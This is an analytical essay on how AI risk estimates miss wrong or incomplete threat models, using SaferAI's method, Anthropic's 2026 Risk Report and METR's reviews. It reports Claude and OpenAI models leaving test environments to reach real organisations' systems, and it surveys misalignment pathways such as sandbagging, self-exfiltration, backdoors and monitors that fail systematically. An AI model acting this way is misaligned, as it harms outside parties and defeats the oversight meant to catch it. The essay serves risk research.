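# Accounting for the chance that threat models are wrong in estimates of catastrophic AI risk

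## Threat models, risk estimates and the ways a model can be wrong

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Developers and some governments want to know how likely such a system is to contribute to a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or a long power grid failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the legal background. California's Senate Bill 53 ties catastrophic risk to events with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model and estimate such risks by "state of the art" methods, but does not specify them.

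No AI catastrophe has happened, so analysts cannot count past cases. They have to assume an account of how the harm would come about and then put numbers on it. If the account is wrong, the estimate can be far too low, however carefully they chose the numbers. The additional risk from a wrong account is called *second-order risk*.

A *threat model* is an account of the actors, steps and conditions through which an AI system could lead to serious harm. A page on LessWrong, a forum for writing about AI and rationality, describes it more simply as a story of how a particular risk plays out. In cybersecurity the term implies an attacker, but some AI risks have no clear threat actor, so Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers "risk modelling". Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk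 Management*, likewise treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually deals with an adversary. AI safety researchers often use "threat model" more loosely, as this section does, because an account of an accident can be wrong in the same ways as an account of an attack.

A threat model usually contains several *pathways*, each a specific chain of steps from an AI capability or behaviour to a catastrophe. For example, a group asks an AI system for help with a pathogen, gets past the filters, makes the pathogen and releases it.

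Developers and regulators act on threat models mainly through capability thresholds and benchmarks. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers usually use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to check whether a system has reached the threshold. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk, and a benchmark score only an input to a risk estimate, because the harm also depends on who uses the system and against whom.

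A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six outside reviewers examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The case makes two claims. The first is that a misaligned AI (one with aims that its developers did not intend) would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is that tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The first claim is a threat model, which no test of Gemini can confirm.

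### From a threat model to a number

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a detailed method for turning a threat model into a numerical risk estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

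In the first two steps, the analysts combine types of attacker, target and method of attack into hundreds of scenarios, then cut these to nine by asking which have been common, which are realistic and where AI would help. They split each scenario into four factors: the number of actors who try, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. They split the probability of success further, into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as gaining initial access or moving through a network.

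The other four steps supply numbers:

- Past incidents and expert review give a baseline for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI.
- The analysts choose benchmarks as indicators of AI ability. They use Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities.
- Experts say what each factor would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest that the AI could reliably solve. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, language models played the experts.
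- A Monte Carlo simulation draws values at random from the experts' ranges, recomputes the result for each draw, and so produces a distribution of expected annual damage.

At the centre of the method is a multiplication. If a pathway has $k$ steps that must all succeed, its probability is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

where each $p_i$ is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If several alternative paths lead to the same harm, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-P_1)(1-P_2)\cdots(1-P_K)$, provided the paths are independent. Multiplying the probability of success by the number of attempts a year gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying again by the damage per success gives expected annual harm.

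In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk with the AI available at the time was above the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published them so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

### An invented example

A smaller model makes the arithmetic easier to follow. All its figures are invented and describe no real system.

Suppose that groups make 2 serious attempts a year to cause a catastrophe with the help of a certain AI system. In each attempt there is a 5% chance that the AI gives decisive help, a 10% chance that the safeguards fail to stop the group, and a 10% chance that the attempt then becomes a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is

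$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.001 \text{ a year,}$$

or one in a thousand years. (At so low a rate, the expected number in a year and the probability of at least one are practically the same.) This threat model, with these numbers, is the *reference model*: the one from which the analyst calculates the headline estimate.

### Three kinds of error

Nuclear engineers have used calculations of this type since the 1970s and have settled terms for the ways they can be wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty in its guidance document NUREG-1855. For AI, these correspond to wrong numbers, wrong structure and missing pathways.

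*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers in a model whose structure the analyst assumes is correct. In the invented example, the chance of decisive help might be 15% instead of the analyst's 5%, which would make the true rate 0.003 a year.

A structural error can leave every measured number intact. Suppose a tester checks the safeguards over attempts of all kinds and finds, correctly, that they fail in 10% of them. But an AI that can give decisive help with a weapon may also be good at helping its user evade the filters, and suppose that in those attempts the safeguards fail half the time. The true rate is

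$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.50 \times 0.10 = 0.005 \text{ a year,}$$

five times the headline figure. The tester's 10% is still right as an average, because the safeguards fail in only about 7.9% of the other attempts. The mistake was to treat decisive help and safeguard failure as independent.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is "rarely justified", since a system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at the others. Correcting this is laborious because five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own method does not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although more people would presumably try if success became more likely.

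Some structural errors push the risk estimate up. SaferAI's cyber scenarios have no factor for safeguards, because Murray and colleagues judged that determined attackers could get around them. The scenarios also leave out the new defences that companies would adopt in response. Both omissions tend to make the estimated risk too high.

A missing pathway, or *unlisted pathway*, is a route to catastrophe that the threat model does not contain. The threat model in the example covers only catastrophes that begin with a malicious group. Suppose the same AI system also maintains software for a power grid, and faulty changes could bring the grid down for weeks at a rate of 0.002 a year. The true total is then 0.003 a year, and two thirds of it does not depend on any of the four numbers.

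The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case looked for ways to cause severe harm without expert stealth and found similar accidents that had already happened. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident involved concealment or a misaligned AI. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, so the argument depends mostly on CrowdStrike. Still, the accidents show that one accepted change under ordinary oversight can do enormous damage, which weakens the premise that an AI would need expert stealth to do the same.

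Wrong structure and missing pathways are both forms of *misspecification*. The boundary between them is not sharp, and the NRC admits that the boundary between parameters and structure can blur as well. But adding a real missing pathway can only raise the total risk. Jackson and colleagues accordingly suggest that many current AI risk estimates are in effect lower bounds, which may be useful for comparing countermeasures but are poorly suited to safety assurance. Networks of the kind used in SaferAI's method normally include a "leak" term, the probability that the harm occurs by some route outside the model. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, which leaves those routes out of the estimate. They also accept that their choice of scenarios leans towards attacks that have been common in the past.

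### Why wider error bars do not cover the rest

An analyst who is unsure of a model will naturally widen the ranges around its numbers. SaferAI's simulation uses such ranges, and Murray and colleagues state that all the randomness in it represents uncertainty about parameters.

Widening the ranges may not change the mean estimate. If the analyst draws the three probabilities in the example independently, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The mean estimate therefore stays at 0.001 a year however wide the ranges become, as long as each range keeps the same average.

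The mean does rise when the draws are correlated. Suppose one expert halves all three probabilities and another raises all three by half. Their estimates are 0.000125 and 0.003375, with a mean of 0.00175. The NRC requires analysts to allow for this effect where it is significant, and SaferAI's simulation captures some of it by taking all the values in a draw from the same expert. But both experts in the example still multiply along the same chain. Their disagreement over the numbers doesn't address whether safeguards fail more often in the attempts where the AI's help is decisive, and it doesn't account for the power grid.

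Very wide ranges can still include the right answer by luck. If each of the three probabilities could be three times higher or lower, the estimate runs from about 0.00004 to 0.027, which includes both 0.003 and 0.005. As experts learn more about the three probabilities, the range narrows around 0.001 and eventually excludes the true value, so the analyst becomes more confident in an estimate that is no more accurate.

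The omission also distorts decisions about safeguards. Halving their failure rate cuts the estimate from 0.001 to 0.0005. But if the grid pathway exists, the true total falls only from 0.003 to 0.0025, a reduction of one sixth instead of the half the analyst expected.

Expert review, as analysts usually practise it, can also miss steps or scenarios that a model leaves out. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, along with the reasons given for them. They then sent the model to a cybersecurity expert and warned that some values might be false. One change cut the chance that attackers collect the data they need for extortion from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three false values. This is decent evidence that a reviewer can catch a bad number, at least in a field with a long record of incidents, but it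 doesn't show that the reviewer would have noticed a missing step or scenario, because the researchers removed neither.

### Risk, uncertainty and the tools of finance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the underlying distinction, reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He wrote that the measurable kind is "not in effect an uncertainty at all" (quoted in Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda*). He was writing about profit. A firm can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost only if it knows the odds.

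In Knight's terms, a Monte Carlo simulation over parameters handles risk. A pathway missing from the model is uncertainty in the full sense, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge this when they call wholly new AI-enabled attacks "unknown unknowns" that need a different approach from theirs. Doubt about a model's structure often falls between the two, because an analyst may be able to write down several credible models but have no agreed way to weight them. Economists call this *ambiguity*.

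Nuclear regulators deal with unmeasurable risk outside the calculation. The NRC holds that no analysis can address a failure mode nobody knows about, so it relies on defence in depth (several layers of protection), performance monitoring and *safety margins* (the distance engineers keep between a measured value and a limit). This is sensible, but it does not determine how large a margin should be.

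Finance has done more to quantify that question, largely because it had to. Banks and insurers commit large sums every day based on models they know are imperfect, and Touzet and colleagues note that banking regulation requires them to estimate their risks. The industry uses the term *model risk* for the harm that can follow from relying on a wrong or misused model. Banks, insurers and economists have built measures of how far a wrong model could mislead them, along with rules for making decisions when they trust no single model. Unlike AI developers, they can also check their models against outcomes, for example by comparing a trading desk's forecast for a day with that day's loss. Jackson and colleagues point out that models of AI catastrophe have no outcomes to check against.

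## How a current AI risk report handles what its threat model leaves out

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report*, an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own systems. The report's equation for misalignment risk has a separate term for pathways that are not on the company's list. Anthropic argues that this term is small, whereas SaferAI set a similar term in its cyber model to zero.

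The assessment covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic considers three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. In the first, which it worked out most formally, an AI with broad access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely.

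### The equation

Anthropic lists eight pathways by which this could happen:

- The model holds back effort across a wide range of safety research ("diffuse sandbagging").
- It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
- It plants backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models.
- It poisons the training data of future models.
- It copies itself to outside computers and operates there on its own.
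- It keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the developer.
- It undermines research at other large AI developers.
- It undermines decisions within major governments.

The February edition, also called Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), had the same eight, followed by a short section on other pathways. In August Anthropic made those other pathways part of the equation. In simplified notation, the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment is

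$$R = R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{unlisted}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The first two terms cover unintended misalignment, through the eight pathways and through any others. The third covers misalignment that a person or another AI deliberately builds in.

Anthropic then divides the listed term by type of misalignment. Some misalignment is already known, because the company has observed it. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular situations. For each type, the harm is roughly a product of three quantities:

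$$R_{\text{listed}} = \sum_i q_i \, h_i \, u_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the chance that misalignment of type $i$ exists, $h_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u_i$ is the chance that nobody stops the harm in time. Anthropic rates these in words and supports most of the ratings with a numbered claim.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists ($q$) | Expected harm if it does ($h$) | Chance that nobody stops it ($u$) |
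|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (already observed) | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, for $q$ and $h$ together (Claim 4) | | Low (Claim 5) |

The risk in the middle row depends almost entirely on Claim 3. Pervasive misalignment is the worst case, and Anthropic thinks its countermeasures are only "somewhat likely" to work against it. The risk in this row is therefore small only if pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

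Anthropic concludes that misalignment in its current models is "very unlikely" by combining four lines of evidence, none of which supports that rating by itself. Experience with earlier Claude models makes it "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave make it "somewhat unlikely", partly because the resulting behaviour was easy to spot. The way the company trained the current models also makes it "somewhat unlikely", and its alignment assessment, a set of tests for misaligned behaviour, makes it "unlikely". Combining the four is reasonable only to the extent that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason.

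### The assumption underneath

Several factors in the equation could be wrong for the same reason, because much of the evidence for them depends on Claim 1, the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control the models. Claim 1 is a premise behind these factors rather than one of them. When Anthropic has not seen a kind of misalignment, it often infers that this kind is rare, which is sound only if a misaligned model could not have hidden its misalignment.

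Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that oversight would reveal the problem 95% of the time if it existed and never raises a false alarm. If oversight finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives a remaining probability of

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90} \approx 0.6\%.$$

Now suppose the model hides the problem well enough that oversight would reveal it only 10% of the time. The same clean result then leaves the probability of a problem at about 9%, hardly lower than at the start.

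Claim 5, that Anthropic would probably stop the harm in time, has a similar dependence. For threats inside the company that Anthropic could reverse, other than sandbagging, the argument is that a misaligned model would probably try many times, many of the attempts would happen where monitors could see them, a monitor would probably catch at least one, and staff would then deal with the problem. If the monitor's misses are independent, a monitor that catches one attempt in five will catch at least one of ten with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. But a monitor that cannot detect a certain kind of behaviour will miss every attempt of that kind. This is the same false independence assumption as in the invented example, though it is harder to see here.

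Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It names four limitations of its analysis:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.
- Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, might be more common than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

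All four are doubts about the models or the tests. None of them is a doubt about the list of pathways.

### Why Anthropic thinks the list is long enough

Anthropic defends its list of eight pathways in Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". The argument takes up about two pages, compared with nine for Claim 1 and twelve for Claim 3. Anthropic says it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with these eight. For each pathway, it believes it has a strong case that the harm is unlikely or that it would detect and stop the harm.

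The second half of this argument doesn't support the claim. Showing that each listed pathway is safe gives reason to think $R_{\text{listed}}$ is small, but doesn't bear directly on $R_{\text{unlisted}}$. The only remaining support is the effort that went into the search. That effort is some evidence, because people who work with these systems every day are more likely than most to think of the obvious pathways. But it is hard to convert into a probability, and Claim 7 includes no test of how many pathways such a search tends to miss.

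A better defence is that Anthropic's evidence against unknown severe misalignment doesn't depend on the pathway. If the models have no such misalignment, it can't cause a catastrophe through any pathway, listed or not. Claims 1 and 3 therefore cover part of the unlisted term too, but that term then depends on the same premise as the rest. The defence doesn't apply to known misalignment, which Anthropic agrees is present and expects to do little harm.

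Claim 8, on deliberately engineered misalignment, is that an attacker would struggle to insert a capable backdoor that escaped detection, and would probably lack a motive to cause a catastrophe this way. The claim about motive is a judgement about people, so no evaluation of the models can check it.

### What METR made of the argument

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and describe their review as relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

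The reviewers' best guess is that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but for different reasons. They attribute the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They think the document falls well short of what is needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

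Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This is probably their most serious criticism, because a finding of low risk is not evidence if the methods would have produced it either way.

The case therefore depends mostly on the models' limited capability. Anthropic relies on this again in Claim 4, arguing that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that current models can't. This may well be true, but it is the part of the case that each new model is most likely to weaken. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, likewise accepts that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

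METR (2026) had taken a similar position in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In both reviews, outside experts accepted the rating partly or mainly for reasons other than Anthropic's argument for it.

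### The filters that did not run

The biological weapons section of the August report contains a clear case of a false assumption. Anthropic uses separate filters, called classifiers, to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

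When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had one of its models search every message people had sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 transcripts and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

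Anthropic's February assessment missed a pathway. The company writes in its August report that the assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A tester could have measured the classifiers' failure rate on ordinary traffic very precisely without discovering that some traffic never reached them.

How much a channel with no safeguards changes an estimate depends on what share of attempts go through it. In the invented example, the safeguards fail in 10% of attempts and the headline rate is 0.001 catastrophes a year. If 5% of attempts go through such a channel, the overall failure rate is $0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.145$, and the rate of catastrophe rises to 0.00145 a year. If malicious groups learn about the channel and half of all attempts go through it, the failure rate is 0.55 and the rate of catastrophe is 0.0055 a year. The gap in the safeguards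 is the same size in both cases, but more attackers know about it in the second. An analyst can learn little about what attackers know from the volume of innocent traffic.

There was also a structural error, because the fault that disabled the blocking disabled the logging too. As a result, the records that might have exposed the problem were missing from the usual place. It would have been wrong to multiply the failure rates of the filters and logs as if they were separate layers of protection.

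Anthropic has since revised its rating for February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded more generally that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a sensible response to finding an unlisted pathway, and more informative than the search for actual misuse. Eleven months without known harm may be due to luck or a shortage of attackers among the contractors, but the discovery is direct evidence of how well Anthropic understood its own systems.

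### The tests that were not offline

A second false assumption was that Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations were offline, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own evaluations. It disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

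The mistake about the connection is a structural error, because anyone diagramming how such a test might cause harm would have drawn a barrier between the model and the outside world that these tests did not have. As is standard in such evaluations, the models were also running without the cyber safeguards Anthropic includes in its released models, so isolation mattered more than usual.

The incidents also suggest that a parameter was wrong. In its later assessment, Anthropic attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning about evidence and recklessness in pursuit of a task, two faults it had already described in earlier models. It did not regard either as a new kind of misalignment, but it wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. This revises $h$ for known misalignment, a quantity it rates as low in Claim 2. Anthropic published Claim 2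 before it had reviewed the transcripts of a further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

It is debatable whether the incidents also count as an unlisted pathway. None of the eight pathways clearly describes a model that attacks unrelated organisations while trying to finish an exercise set by its developer. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, so the incidents don't show that a catastrophic pathway is missing. But the better defence of Claim 7 doesn't cover them, because known misalignment did real harm by a route that was not on the list.

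Other findings favour Anthropic's argument and are consistent with Claims 1 and 3. The company found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence, no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between models. Yet the incidents went unnoticed, the earliest for about seven months. Claim 1 is meant to rule out a model that hides what it does, but evidence of misalignment can also be absent because nobody has looked in the right place. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the set that contained the January incident. A wider search, of about 481 million, found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

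The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose weeks of uneventful public use had reassured METR in March. The incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote, but it makes an uneventful record weaker evidence than it seemed at the time.

Two further results weaken particular steps in the August argument. First, Claim 3 rests partly on experience with earlier models, which is informative if the current model resembles them, but Mythos 5 appears to be an outlier on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. In a reconstruction of one type of exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Second, when Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, but a type that reviews transcripts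 afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the four. So at least some misses are systematic, and many attempts would not necessarily have exposed them.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it wrote that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this on the models' written reasoning, but after further experiments it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards the answer that let them continue. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs on that basis.

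### Disclosure and the higher rating

Outsiders can criticise all of this largely because Anthropic published it. They can see that Claim 7 is thin because the company stated it as a separate claim, when it could have left out the unlisted term without making the report look less rigorous. Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 check the draft against internal records, and published the resulting criticisms. One was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Another was that some evaluations had leaked into the training data, which makes good results on them less informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A Claude model is hardly an independent reviewer of Claude models, a conflict of interest noted in the review, but the criticisms were specific and unflattering to the company.

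The Next Web reports that Anthropic discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps in their own systems. Disclosure has already had this effect on Anthropic itself, which began the search that uncovered its evaluation incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses several more admissions, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. A company that expected only punishment for these disclosures would have little reason to keep making them.

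Anthropic's openness has limits. It fully redacted an incident that the Mythos 5 review judged to be among the most informative about alignment. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so when the August report came out.

The misalignment rating stayed "very low" through June and had risen to "low" by August. In February it was "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic rated a model called Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had called the risk from Mythos 5 "low", so that it matched the "very low" in the body of the document. The company attributed the August rating to the recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

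Anthropic added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It published the higher rating of "low" because events had made it less sure of its threat model. The Mythos 5 review noted that senior people at the company had argued on both sides of the decision. In terms of second-order risk, the higher rating allows for the chance that the argument is wrong. The size of this allowance is hard to judge because the step from "very low" to "low" has no stated numerical value.

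## Adding the chance that the risk argument is flawed

Anthropic did not put a number on its doubts about its own argument. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a simple formula for doing so. The three researchers, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were thinking of disasters that scientists consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. They point out that when an expert calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, that figure is the chance of disaster *if the expert's argument is sound*.

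### The formula

Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one ($\neg A$, "not A"), so

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and } \neg A).$$

Each term on the right is the probability of the condition multiplied by the probability of catastrophe under that condition, which gives

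$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

The headline estimate is only $P(X \mid A)$. In the invented example it is 0.001 a year. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 2% a year if it is. Then

$$P(X) = 0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.00195 \text{ a year,}$$

nearly double the headline figure. Slightly more than half of this comes from the second term, which the reference model doesn't contain. If the developer halves the failure rate of its safeguards and the second term stays the same, the total falls by 24% instead of 50%. Even perfect safeguards against the listed pathway would leave 0.001 a year.

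The correction matters most when the estimated risk is very small. Ord and colleagues take an estimate of one in a billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate.

Doubt about an argument could also lower an estimate. Rearranging the formula shows when:

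$$P(X) - P(X \mid A) = P(\neg A)\,\big[P(X \mid \neg A) - P(X \mid A)\big].$$

The total rises only if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound. Ord and colleagues reply that if the headline estimate is one in a billion, practically any other value will be higher. A rise is less certain for AI, because headline estimates are often much larger and some modelling errors exaggerate the risk. The omissions in SaferAI's cyber scenarios, for example, tend to exaggerate it.

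### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues find the usual distinction between parameter and model uncertainty too crude because it leaves out arithmetic errors and mistakes in the underlying science. They instead divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed because of an error in theory. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the way the planet conducts heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay also heats it. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved an error in the model. The designers at Los Alamos understood the physics but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error in calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

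If $T$ and $M$ mean that the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose, and $C$ that the calculations are correct, then

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

The model's adequacy depends on the theory's, but Ord and colleagues assume that the arithmetic being correct is independent of both. An analyst who gives the three factors probabilities of 99%, 97% and 99% can multiply them to get about a 95% chance that the argument has no flaw, which leaves the 5% chance of a flaw used in the example.

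In an AI risk estimate, a missing pathway or a false independence assumption is a failure of the model, and a bug in the simulation code is a failure of calculation. The claim that a misaligned AI would need expert stealth to do severe harm is closer to theory. Unlike physicists, AI risk analysts have no theories with a long record of successful predictions, so 99% is probably too high for the first factor.

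### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues offer indirect evidence on error rates, all of it from 2008 or earlier. They begin with biomedical papers, of which about 6 in 100,000 were retracted. One statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

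To estimate how often calculations are wrong, Ord and colleagues look at hospitals, where staff get the dose of a drug wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases. They suggest a lower rate, one mistake per thousand simple calculations, for people who estimate risks, because these people probably have more time and are better at arithmetic. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, and audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets.

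These figures show that careful people make mistakes, but they don't measure how often a catastrophic risk estimate has a flaw that matters. Most of the errors in the journal sample came from rounding and transcription, and many such errors wouldn't change a paper's conclusion. Anthropic's discoveries about its own filters and tests are more relevant. Within a year, it found two false assumptions in its safety arrangements, which suggests that flaws of some kind are much more common than 1 in 20.

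The frequency of flaws and the risk given a flaw have to refer to the same kind of flaw, so using that higher frequency in the formula also means changing the risk. Suppose half of all such arguments have some flaw, but only a tenth of the flawed ones have a serious one, which raises the yearly risk to 0.02. The other flaws leave it at 0.001. The average risk given a flaw is then 0.0029, and the total is still 0.00195. An analyst who combines the 50% frequency of all flaws with the 0.02 risk from serious ones gets 0.0105, more than five times too high.

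### The collider estimates

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on safety studies for two particle colliders. The first collider was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States. Some physicists had suggested that a collider might create a *strangelet*, a clump of exotic matter that could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter.

Cosmic rays cause similar or more violent collisions all the time, and the usual argument for safety is that the Moon and stars have survived them. But a strangelet from a cosmic ray would fly off at great speed, whereas a collider could produce a slow one, which would be more likely to interact with ordinary matter. An influential 1999 study therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Strangelets from these would slow down and end up inside new stars, so the observed rate of supernovae limits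 how many there can be. The study put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

This argument has around 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error in modelling or calculation, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk estimate. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

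After correcting for this, however, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion a year, below the earlier bound. The case is good evidence that experts can overlook a flaw in an important safety argument, but it is no evidence that the true risk is high when they do.

In the second study, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes without harm. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

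Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$. A figure this small can only be the risk assuming the argument is sound, because nobody can be that sure of an argument.

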